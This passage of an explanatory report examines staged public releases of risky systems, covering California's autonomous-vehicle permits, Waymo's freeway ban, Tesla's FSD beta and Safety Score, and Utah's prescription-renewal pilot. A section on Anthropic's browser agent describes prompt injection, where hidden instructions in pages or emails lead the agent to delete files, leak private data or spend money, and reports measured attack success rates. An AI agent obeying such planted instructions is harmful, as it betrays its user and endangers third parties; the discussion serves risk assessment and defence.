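- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed
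- safety problems peculiar to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- the company's operations

The DMV decided against asking for all the evidence because it "may be highly technical and voluminous". The DMV doesn't require a particular standard, so a company can follow UL 4600 or something else as long as it says which. DMV staff judge the application and may consult outside experts, who are bound by contract to secrecy.

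So the DMV does more than check that a safety case exists, but less than Edge Case did for Aurora. A description can reveal a missing argument, but it is much less likely to reveal a careless test, because the manufacturer writes it. The DMV can ask for more information about particular incidents, and the quality of its review will depend on how often it asks and whether its staff can recognize a weak answer.

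The DMV also dropped a proposal that companies report every material change to the safety case within ten business days, after commenters objected that nobody could tell which changes were material. A company must still apply again for seven listed kinds of change, including major changes to the operating limits or the system's abilities, and the DMV can refuse the application. The company must also test with a driver in a new area before it runs vehicles there without one.

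Companies first have to submit a description one stage too late. The review that the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash would have come before testing with a safety driver. In California, a company with a permit for that stage may test anywhere in the state. The DMV sets requirements for test drivers' training and driving records, which is sensible because the drivers are the main protection. But those requirements probably would not have revealed how Uber's software was designed or the decision to send one operator out alone.

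### Waymo loses the freeways

The revised rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions instead of suspending its permit. On 11 November 2026, it used this power to ban Waymo from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another Waymo car had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It also limited its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed its performance.

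MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo can't use driverless tests on California freeways to show that it has fixed the fault, so it will presumably have to use simulation, closed courses, cars with safety drivers or freeways elsewhere.

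The DMV was right to act despite Waymo's good crash record, because the record's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways. The DMV withdrew permission for motorways, where the public evidence was thinnest, and kept it for city streets, where the evidence is strong. It also acted on early warning signs. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody does not appear in crash statistics, but the next one might hit a road crew.

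### The utilities commission's permits

The DMV's new rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC runs four programmes, which differ in whether a safety driver is present and whether passengers pay. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024) requires applicants to have a matching DMV permit for each. The table's last column draws on the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

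| Programme | Safety driver | Fares | Who approves | Waymo's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Staff | July 2019 |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Staff | February 2022 |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Staff | November 2022 |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | The commissioners, by vote | August 2023 |

Waymo took four years to get through all four stages. Almost two of those years passed between September 2021, when the DMV first gave it a deployment permit, and the CPUC's decision to let it charge fares for driverless rides.

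For every programme, the applicant must attest that it has operated on California roads for at least 30 days under the relevant DMV permit. A single representative car is enough. This is the weakest evidence in the system, because one car in a month would meet few of the unusual situations that a fleet meets in a week. The CPUC accepts this attestation without verifying it, though the company must state where the car drove and for how many hours a day.

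The driverless programmes also require a passenger safety plan, which covers people in and around the car when no driver is there to help. The company must explain how riders will find the right vehicle, reach support staff and get out safely, and how it will prevent assaults if strangers share a ride. It must also explain how all this will work for passengers with disabilities. In its guidance, the CPUC encourages applicants to name the "triggers" that would make them change their approach as the service grows, which is close to asking for acceptance criteria. In the driverless pilot, staff receive the plan for information only. For paid driverless service, staff study the plan and the public's comments on it, then draft a resolution for the commissioners to vote on.

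For the Uber, Nuro and Lucid robotaxi, the steps after the test miles will probably take the most time. A developer with 100 driverless cars reaches 50,000 miles when each has driven 500. A company new to paid driverless service then needs the DMV's decision on deployment, 30 days of operation and the commissioners' vote. But the partners plan to launch within about four months of their first driverless tests on public roads.

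### Expanding, and coming back after a suspension

A company that already has all its permits goes through a shorter approval process. In March 2025 the DMV approved a larger area for Waymo, and CPUC staff approved the updated safety plan on 1 May, 45 days later. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger expansion, which included San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle model, the Ojai. Waymo sent the CPUC its revised plan in January 2026, and anyone could protest within 20 days.

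The approved operating limits for that expansion cover all types of road, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice. These limits are the maximum the permit allows. Waymo says that it expands in increments and validates each new area before operating there without a driver. Those increments are the real stages of the release, but the permit doesn't specify them. A developer could add a new city and a new vehicle in the same week without breaking the permit's terms, but it would then have trouble working out which one had caused a rise in hard braking.

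When the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023, the company's right to carry passengers lapses automatically. The rules for resuming service are less clear. One CPUC decision requires the commission itself to determine that resuming is safe, while a later one states only that service may not resume before the DMV restores the company's permit. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, would let staff restore permission to carry passengers once the company shows that it has resolved the problem. Waymo had asked for staff to have this authority. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to have it only for pilots with a safety driver, and only where the suspension didn't involve safety or misleading anyone.

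### Great Britain and the European Union

In Great Britain a company can test on public roads with a safety driver without a special permit if it obeys the ordinary law. Under the government's code of practice, it should write a safety case and publish a shortened version, but no authority has to approve the case before testing begins. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. The transport secretary authorises them against a safety standard at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's comparison. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company remains legally responsible for how it drives. The Act leaves the details of the evidence to regulations. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case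 for the authority to assess.

The Act also creates permits of up to five years for passenger services. The local taxi-licensing authority must consent to any service that resembles a taxi, so a city has a veto that San Francisco and Los Angeles lack. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilots of such services from spring 2026 and planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

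The European Union approves a model of vehicle rather than a stage of its release. Under a 2022 regulation, a national authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and has the vehicle tested. The approval is then valid throughout the Union. Of the systems described here, this one involves the most direct review of the safety argument. The regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is one per 250 million miles, which test driving could not demonstrate before approval, so the authority has to rely on argument and simulation. As adopted, the regulation also limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. This limits exposure only loosely, because it does not restrict how far or where the cars drive, though member states still control where they may operate.

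The EU's AI Act has its own rules for trials in real-world conditions. They apply to systems that rank emergency calls, triage emergency patients or help to run water and power supplies, but not to vehicles, which have separate legislation. The developer submits a test plan to a national authority, which reviews that plan rather than a safety case for the product. Unless national law says otherwise, the developer may start if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, so a test could go ahead without anyone having read the plan. The test may last six months, with one extension of the same length. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Test subjects must also give informed consent, which would be hard to obtain from someone phoning about a heart attack.

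The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer works on a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. Utah has a comparable arrangement, under which it agreed terms with a company whose program renews prescriptions. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026, and each country was to have a sandbox by then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A developer planning a trial should therefore check the current dates.

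### The dispute over permits by stage

Supporters of stage-by-stage permits want someone other than the developer to have a say before the public is exposed. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, says the new rules support the industry's growth while making manufacturers more accountable. Some companies agree. Daniel Goff of Kodiak, which makes self-driving trucks, praised the rules for allowing innovation under "strong state oversight". Kodiak had been shut out of California altogether, so it had reason to welcome any rules that let it in. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the old rules excluded heavy trucks while the technology advanced in states such as Texas.

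Granting permission in stages also lets the authority withdraw part of it without imposing a total ban. In November the DMV could withdraw permission for freeways and leave the rest of Waymo's service running. If it had been forced to choose between full permission and none, it might well have waited for an injury before acting.

The Los Angeles transport department asked the CPUC to require a fresh 30 days of experience for certain changes to the operating limits, and gave freeways as an example. Waymo and Zoox objected that the requirement exists to give newcomers some time on the road, and the proposed decision adopts their position. After what happened in November, freeways look like a well-chosen example. But a month with one car would probably not have revealed the trouble with construction zones, so a fixed period is less useful than requiring evidence for each new type of road in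 proportion to the danger.

The companies' main complaint is delay. On their blog, Inside Global Tech, Covington's lawyers point to the lead time that companies have to allow for under the new rules. Delay can also harm the public. On Waymo's own figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so a three-month delay to a service that would drive a million miles a month would mean about nine more injury crashes. This is a good reason to let companies with a long record in similar conditions expand faster, but not to shorten the first stages for newcomers.

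Regulators also tend to write rules for the kind of machine they have in mind. The CPUC's 19-point inspection list for charter vehicles includes windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer. Zoox's robotaxi lacks all three, so the company had to apply for exemptions from rules meant to protect a human driver, which the car doesn't have. The proposed decision would remove the need for those exemptions. The requirement to begin with a safety driver serves a real purpose, but it is harder to adapt to a car without a steering wheel.

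In August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the California DMV over rules that let companies test and deploy heavy driverless trucks, according to CBS News in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, expects the dispute to reach the next governor, who will have to balance labour's concerns against the technology industry's. Meanwhile, the DMV has begun to issue permits, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved to test heavy trucks, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

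These permits all apply only to certain types of product, and many dangerous products are not covered. The hypothetical ice-warning app would need none of California's permits, so the only checks between stages would be those its developers set themselves.

| Stage | Authority | Evidence required | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: testing with a safety driver | DMV | Trained, qualified test drivers; ability to pay damages | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke |
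| California: driverless testing | DMV | 50,000 miles with a driver (500,000 for heavy vehicles); description of the safety case | As above |
| California: deployment | DMV | The same distance again without a driver; safety case | As above |
| California: free public rides | CPUC staff | DMV testing permit; 30 days of operation; safety plan if driverless | Automatic if the DMV suspends or revokes |
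| California: paid driverless rides | CPUC commissioners | DMV deployment permit; 30 days of operation; safety plan open to public comment | As above |
| Great Britain: self-driving vehicles | Transport secretary | Proof of meeting the legal standard, with details in regulations | Can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| EU: approval of a vehicle type | National approval authority | Safety concept, audit and tests | Can withdraw approval |
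| EU: real-world test under the AI Act | National market surveillance authority | Test plan; subjects' consent | Can suspend or end the test |

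## Choosing the limits of the first public beta

Many products need no permit, and permits leave most of a beta's limits to the developer, who therefore has to decide how small to start.

| Choice | Reason for a tight limit | What the developer can't learn under it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Skilled or well-briefed people recover from more of the system's mistakes | How everyone else copes |
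| Where it runs | Staff can inspect the place beforehand and get there quickly after an accident | Which faults occur only in other places |
| When it runs | The developer can leave out darkness, snow or rush hour | How the system performs in them |
| Which functions are on | Actions that nobody can undo stay off | Whether those functions work, alone or with the others |
| How much use is allowed | Total harm has a ceiling | Which faults are very rare, and which bad habits form slowly |
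| What users are told | People can guard against known weaknesses | What people do who never read the warning |

Most of these limits make the evidence less representative for the same reason that they prevent harm. Suppose the app's 300 invited cyclists cross icy stretches 3,000 times without a fall. By the rule of three, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fall. But the general release will include many beginners, and if nearly all the testers ride through every winter, beginners may account for only 150 of the crossings. For beginners, the developers can then be 95% confident only that fewer than one crossing in 50 ends in a fall.

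Limiting the number of users avoids this drawback. Three hundred people drawn at random from everyone who wants the app provide less evidence than 5,000 would, but they still represent the people who want to use it. A developer that wants to cut expected harm by 90% should therefore usually admit a tenth as many people before considering a beta for experts only. Restrictions on place, weather or type of user make sense when the developer can identify the danger they prevent, or when a single failure would be so bad that limiting the number of users is not enough. Even a random draw represents only the people who applied, and early applicants tend to be enthusiasts, so the developer might reserve 50 of the 300 places for people who rarely cycle in winter.

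Without a cap on each person's use, a few couriers might ride half the miles, and the results would mostly reflect their routes. But people relax as they get used to a system, as Uber's operator in Tempe did, and a beta that limits everyone to ten uses can't reveal that. The developer can cap most users and let a small, closely watched group use the system as much as they like.

The developer also has to enforce the limits. Waymo's software keeps its cars out of excluded streets, and its safety board can cap the fleet's total miles. An instruction not to use a system in fog is weaker, because someone has to notice the fog and remember the instruction. Developers should test such instructions like any other part of the product. For the ice-warning app, they could ask 20 new users what it means when the app gives no warning. If five answer that the road is clear, the instructions need rewriting.

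### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla on ordinary streets while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla gave a beta version to a small group of customers in October 2020. A year later, it began admitting other owners who had paid for FSD, based on their Safety Score, which rated their driving from 0 to 100. At first, they needed a score of 100. *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99* (Nedelea, 2021) reports that Tesla lowered the requirement by one point with version 10.3 in late October. Tesla lowered it again to 98 in November and to 80 in September 2022. In November 2022, it opened the beta to every owner in North America who had bought FSD.

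Tesla was strict about who could use the beta but put few limits on where or when they used it. Waymo lets anyone ride, but only in certain areas. Tesla has also limited where its driverless Cybercab operates. The Cybercab began commercial service with a few cars in Austin in September 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator that can make carmakers recall unsafe vehicles.

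The problems with version 10.3 were a good argument for releasing each new version to a few cars first. Tesla delayed it because of a fault with left turns at traffic lights, then withdrew it within about a day of release because some cars were sounding false collision warnings or braking for no reason. Owners went back to version 10.2 until a corrected version arrived, and Tesla formally recalled 11,704 cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had a public beta because internal testers couldn't try every hardware configuration in every condition. That is a fair reason to have a beta, but it doesn't explain why thousands of cars had to get the new version at once. If the fault appeared in one car in 50 on the first day, a batch of 100 cars would have had an 87% chance of revealing it. The drivers' high scores didn't help much either, since a car that brakes for no reason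 mainly endangers the people behind it.

Tesla's next problem was a function it had switched on deliberately. The release notes for 10.3 offered a setting for "rolling stops", in which the car passes a stop sign slowly without stopping. According to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs*, the car could do this at up to 5.6 mph if visibility was clear, every road into the junction had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or cyclists. In early 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove the function. It knew of no related crashes. The last condition relied on the car's ability to detect pedestrians, which was one of the things the beta was meant to test. If the software missed a pedestrian, the car could also roll through the stop sign.

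The third recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 cars in the beta. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports that cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely at stop signs, enter junctions on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond too little to changes in the speed limit. NHTSA asked for the recall on 25 January, and Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had received 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

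Tesla then stopped giving the beta to new users until the corrected software was ready. Owners who already had it could apparently keep using it (Loveday, 2023, *Tesla Won't Ship FSD Beta To New Owners*). This had some merit, because current users had practice in catching the software's mistakes. But the pause only kept the risk from growing, because almost all of the exposure came from cars that already had the beta and were still driving with the faults.

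The number of cars grew 31-fold in the 16 months between the first recall and the third. At each step Tesla announced the score drivers needed, but it set no public target for how well the software had to drive before more people got it.

### What the Safety Score measured

The score predicted how often somebody would crash. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the original formula, which the company derived from 6 billion miles of driving. With the numbers rounded, it is

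predicted collisions per million miles = 0.683 × 1.0145^W × 1.127^B × 1.0196^T × 1.0014^F × 1.318^D

- W is the number of forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles.
- B is the percentage of braking time in which the driver brakes hard.
- T is the percentage of turning time in which the driver turns sharply.
- F is the percentage of following time spent less than a second behind the car in front.
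- D is 1 if the car switched off its automatic steering because the driver ignored three warnings to pay attention, and otherwise 0.

The score is 115.38 minus 22.53 times the predicted collision frequency, and drivers who record zero on every factor get 100. The predicted frequency is 6.5% higher at a score of 99 than at 100, and 13% higher at 98, so the first two reductions in the threshold admitted many more drivers while hardly changing the predicted risk per driver. The threshold therefore mainly controlled the number of testers, which a lottery would have done without making them unrepresentative.

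Nearly everything in the formula measures manual driving. Tesla ignored events that occurred while Autosteer, its older steering feature, was on. Tesla's current page, *Safety Score*, defines the prediction as collisions per million miles "without FSD (Supervised) engaged". Supervising the software takes different skills from braking early and keeping a safe distance. A good supervisor watches a car that usually drives correctly and notices within a second or two when it doesn't.

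The two abilities are probably related, since someone conscientious enough to keep a long following distance for weeks may also watch the road attentively. But the relation is likely to be weak, because people drove unusually carefully to get in and could stop once they were in. Some also got in by luck. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are very careful and have a 60% chance of a perfect score over the qualifying period, while the other 9,000 have a 10% chance. About 600 careful drivers and 900 ordinary ones would then qualify, so most testers would be ordinary drivers.

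D was the only part of the formula that measured supervision, and it had little effect on the score. A driver who ignored three warnings on one day and otherwise drove perfectly would score 95 for that day. Averaging that day with 29 perfect days of the same mileage would give 99.8.

The original formula also rewarded behaviour unrelated to safety. When Tesla calculated warnings per 1,000 miles, it counted miles driven on Autosteer but not the warnings issued during them. A driver with 20 warnings per 1,000 miles by hand and no other faults would score about 95. If she used Autosteer for half her miles, she would score nearly 98 without driving any better. Drivers also lost points for braking hard at a yellow light, so driving through could give a better score. Tesla later corrected both problems. An admission test needs its own trial, because applicants will look for the easiest way to pass.

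A more direct test would be to let applicants use an earlier, simpler feature and measure how well they supervise it. Tesla could also check how well its score worked by comparing each driver's score at admission with how often that driver later looked away or took over too late.

The choice of testers also affects how to read the results. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once per 1,000 miles. If the testers overlook one such mistake in 1,000, there will be one crash per million miles. If ordinary owners overlook one in 200, there will be five times as many crashes per mile after a general release. The developer should therefore count the mistakes that testers corrected as well as the crashes, much as Waymo did with its operators' takeovers.

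The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reports 0.31 accidents per million miles for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) beta away from highways, against 0.68 for Teslas driven without FSD or Autopilot. Some of the difference must come from the drivers, because for most of 2022 people needed a good score to use the beta. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Reports Fewer Crashes, Incidents With Full Self-Driving In 2023 Vs. 2022*, the rate fell to 0.21 in 2023, when anyone who had paid could join. This is evidence that selection didn't explain everything, but the software had also changed, and in 2023 the beta began to drive on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

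### Tesla's case for a large fleet

Severe crashes are so rare that a small beta can't measure their rate. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that cars using FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, or one per 5.3 million. If 1,000 testers each drove 5,000 miles a year with the system, they would have about one major collision a year, too few to tell whether an update had doubled the rate. With 400,000 testers there would be about 380 a year, and a doubling would be obvious within weeks.

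A large fleet also comes across situations that no test team would think of. Tesla trains FSD partly on recordings of situations that, in its words, "most drivers may never encounter in their lifetime". Some faults are tied to a single place. For example, several Teslas went wrong at a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) says Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

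Tesla's *Article 39*, which supports a request for exemptions from European rules, presents the company's results most fully. It compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have safety features such as automatic braking switched on. Major collisions were less frequent with FSD by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets. This is a fairer comparison than one with the average American car, which is much older than the average Tesla.

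Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that its comparison with human driving couldn't adjust for weather, time of day, traffic density or the complexity of the situation. The effect could be large. As a hypothetical example, suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.1 crashes per million miles in easy conditions and one per million in hard conditions. If 90% of FSD miles but only half of manually driven miles are in easy conditions, FSD will have 0.19 crashes per million miles and human drivers 0.55. FSD would look 65% safer despite being equally safe. Tesla compares each type of road separately, which removes part of this effect, so FSD's advantage may well be real, but the data can't show how much of it is.

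Tesla's more closely controlled trials are much smaller. Tesla engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to FSD. By the rule of three, this excludes only collision rates above 3.8 per million miles, about 20 times the rate of major collisions in North America.

A large fleet is useful only if the company records what happens in it. When NHTSA asked about crashes in poor visibility, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complain that Tesla's public statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD in a dangerous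 situation and crashed six seconds later, Tesla's statistics would not count the crash as involving FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses the headline figures as "marketing puffery".

Tesla is right that it needed an enormous fleet to measure severe crashes, but it did not need one to find the faults behind its first three recalls. The false braking appeared within hours, and the release notes described the rolling stops. NHTSA found the faults at junctions in its own tests, with far fewer than 360,000 cars. A developer should add users when it has fixed the common faults and those that remain are too rare for its current users to find.

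### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

In the spring of 2024 Tesla replaced the word "Beta" in the name of its Full Self-Driving system with "Supervised". The new word is an improvement in one respect, because it describes what owners have to do and not just the unfinished state of the product. NHTSA treats the two names as the same system, which it has been investigating on at least two grounds.

The first is traffic violations. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.9 million cars, after 58 reported incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. By December the number of incidents had reached at least 80, according to EVmagz.

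The second is poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of 3.2 million cars, which the agency raised in March to the stage that often precedes a recall. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust or fog. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla had added a function meant to detect when visibility was too poor for them and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla said a later version might have made a difference in three of the nine. Carrier Management (2026) reported that both investigations were still under way in April.

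The visibility crashes show that a documented operating limit can fail in practice. Tesla needed either the software or the driver to recognise when visibility was too poor. The software often didn't, and a driver who has heard no warning has less reason to suspect that the cameras' view is impaired, especially if she can see well enough herself.

Tesla's messages to owners may make this worse. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that the car needs active supervision and is not autonomous, but also advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions". An owner who believes the collision claim has less reason to supervise the car. The senators make this point about over-reliance in their letter, and cite a California judge's ruling of December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. During a beta, developers should include in their warnings their best estimate of how often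 users will have to step in, because a user who knows to expect a serious mistake every few hundred miles will watch for it.

### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began a beta with much tighter limits. The product was an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a person's web browser. Its particular danger is that someone can hide malicious instructions in a page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. It might then delete files, send private data to a stranger or spend money.

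Anthropic limited the number of users, the websites and the agent's actions all at once. It gave access to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive personal plan and blocked the agent from several categories of website, including financial services and pirated content. Users decided which other sites the agent could work on, and it asked for their approval before taking risky steps such as making a purchase.

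Before the launch, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four types of attack specific to browsers, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero. That result is encouraging for those four types, but attackers could develop new ones.

Anthropic said at the time that it wanted these rates much closer to zero before it admitted more people. It opened the agent to everyone on the same plan in November 2025 and to all paying subscribers in December. In November it also reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. That test used an attacker that adapted its attempts, so its result is not directly comparable with the earlier rates, though the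 improvement seems substantial. But "much closer to zero" is a vague criterion. If Anthropic had named a number in August, outsiders could have checked in November whether it had met its own condition.

A lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee less harm when the number of users grows. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains an attack and each user's agent visits 50 pages a day. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, there would be about one successful attack every two days. With 100,000 users and a rate of 1%, there would be five a day, about nine times as many, even though each user would be 11 times safer. A developer planning such an expansion should decide beforehand whether to limit the risk to each user or the total harm, and probably needs to limit both.

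Attacks would also increase with the number of users, because criminals have little reason to target a program with only 1,000. Anthropic was therefore right to rely on simulated attacks. The beta could still show what people asked the agent to do, whether they read the requests for confirmation, and how often the agent made mistakes that weren't caused by an attacker. It could not show any of this for the blocked sites, so letting the agent into bank accounts should count as a new stage with its own evidence.

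### People who never agreed to the test

A browser agent can read and answer emails from its subscribers' colleagues, who have not accepted its terms. On the road, people who don't use a driver-assistance system can be killed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in New Jersey in August 2026 in which a Tesla left its side of the road, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, whose driver died. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths and noted that the federal records were redacted.

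Such a report doesn't establish that the software caused the crash. In June a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, and early accounts blamed driver assistance. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Whatever caused each crash, neither the driver of the SUV nor the woman in her home had any say in which software other people's cars were running.

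A rule that every person at risk must agree would end all road testing, including tests of systems that would save lives. Nobody consents individually to other people's driving. Learners practise on public roads, and carmakers introduce new brakes without asking pedestrians. But the public has a say about learners through laws that require a licence, insurance and usually an experienced companion. When a company sets the limits of a beta alone, it decides for the people it endangers and also profits from the result.

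If individual consent is impossible, the developer can at least meet some of the conditions that would make it reasonable to agree. The most important is that non-users should face no more risk than they would without the test, and whether they do depends on which drivers the system replaces. Suppose a supervised system would have 0.8 crashes per million miles with any driver. It would make the streets safer if it replaced drivers who have 1.5, but more dangerous if it replaced drivers who have 0.5. Tesla's policy of admitting the best drivers first therefore had a drawback for everyone around them, because although these drivers may have been the best supervisors, their own driving least needed replacing.

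The developer can also consult somebody who represents the non-users. American rules for emergency medicine sometimes let researchers test a treatment on unconscious patients who can't consent, but the researchers must first consult the community and publish their plans. A robotaxi company could do the same with a city council and a pedestrians' group, and the ice-warning app's developers could do it with the town's drivers, who will be behind the cyclists when those cyclists brake. The stop rules should count an injury to a non-user at least as heavily as one to a tester.

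A beta label does nothing for non-users, who never see it. But users who switch on unfinished software after a clear warning take on a duty to watch it, and NHTSA describes the driver of a car with FSD as "fully responsible at all times". In the same document, NHTSA also asks whether some of the software's unexpected moves leave the driver too little chance to supervise. If a car has 85 centimetres between its side and the centre line, and the software suddenly steers it sideways at one metre per second, it will cross the line in under a second. An attentive driver who needs a second and a half to notice and react can't prevent this, and the car will already be 65 centimetres into the oncoming lane when she responds.

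The developer keeps the responsibilities that only it can carry out. Only the developer knows how often the fault has occurred in other cars, can correct the software, and decides how many people receive the software. In 2023, NHTSA pressed Tesla to recall a system even though it had "Beta" in its name. A developer that believes the risk to non-users is small could show its confidence by promising, before the first user joins, to compensate any non-user who is injured without waiting for a court to decide whether the driver or the software was at fault.

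## Withdrawing the human check

In most of the betas described so far, somebody could still step in. A Tesla owner could take the wheel, and a user of Anthropic's browser agent could refuse a purchase. Developers eventually want to remove that person, because a robotaxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, and a physician who reads every case before the software acts saves little time. Removing the human check changes the rate of harm by a factor that nobody has yet observed, whereas doubling a fleet doubles exposure but leaves the rate roughly the same.

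Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases and its supervisor catches a fraction c of those errors. Serious errors get through in p × (1 − c) of cases with the supervisor and in p of cases without her. Removing her therefore raises the rate tenfold if she caught 90% of the errors and a hundredfold if she caught 99%. The better the supervisor, the less a developer can learn about the software from a record without harm. By the rule of three, 250 harmless supervised cases put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of harm under supervision, but if the supervisor catches 90% of errors, the software alone could still make serious errors in 12% of cases.

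The developer therefore has to count the errors that the supervisor caught, as Waymo did by simulating its operators' takeovers. This is easier in medicine, because a recommendation that a physician rejects stays on file, and other people can judge how dangerous it was. But neither method detects errors that the supervisor missed and that did no visible harm.

### Why supervisors overlook rare errors

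People get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer, and the operator in Tempe who stopped watching the road is an extreme case. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Tools were 50 times rarer in the second case, but the number of missed tools per image fell only about 12-fold. Reading a medical file is a different task, but a physician who has just approved 99 renewals has similar reasons to hurry through the hundredth.

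Physicians may not check prescription renewals very thoroughly in the first place. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that ordinary practices often put refill requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent lab results or changes in health. The office adds that precise national figures are scarce.

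A developer can measure what share of errors its supervisors miss by planting some. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 fictitious renewals that contain a dangerous fault, their catch rate c is about 70%. When the same reviewers then find no serious error in 250 real cases, the upper limit on the software's serious error rate is 1.2% divided by 0.7, or 1.7%. The planted cases have to look real and be rare enough that the reviewers don't become unusually alert.

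Another way is to have two physicians review every case separately. Suppose the first finds six errors, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second found half of the first one's errors, so she probably finds about half of all errors. Since she found five, the total is probably about ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. The true number may be higher, because an error that is hard for one physician to see is usually hard for the other as well.

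### The terms of Utah's pilot

Utah and Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, made a written plan to withdraw a human check. Doctronic wants its software to renew prescriptions without a physician. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited trial if the agency responsible for those rules agrees. The office, Doctronic and the state's licensing division signed the terms in October 2025, although the published copy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The pilot started in January 2026.

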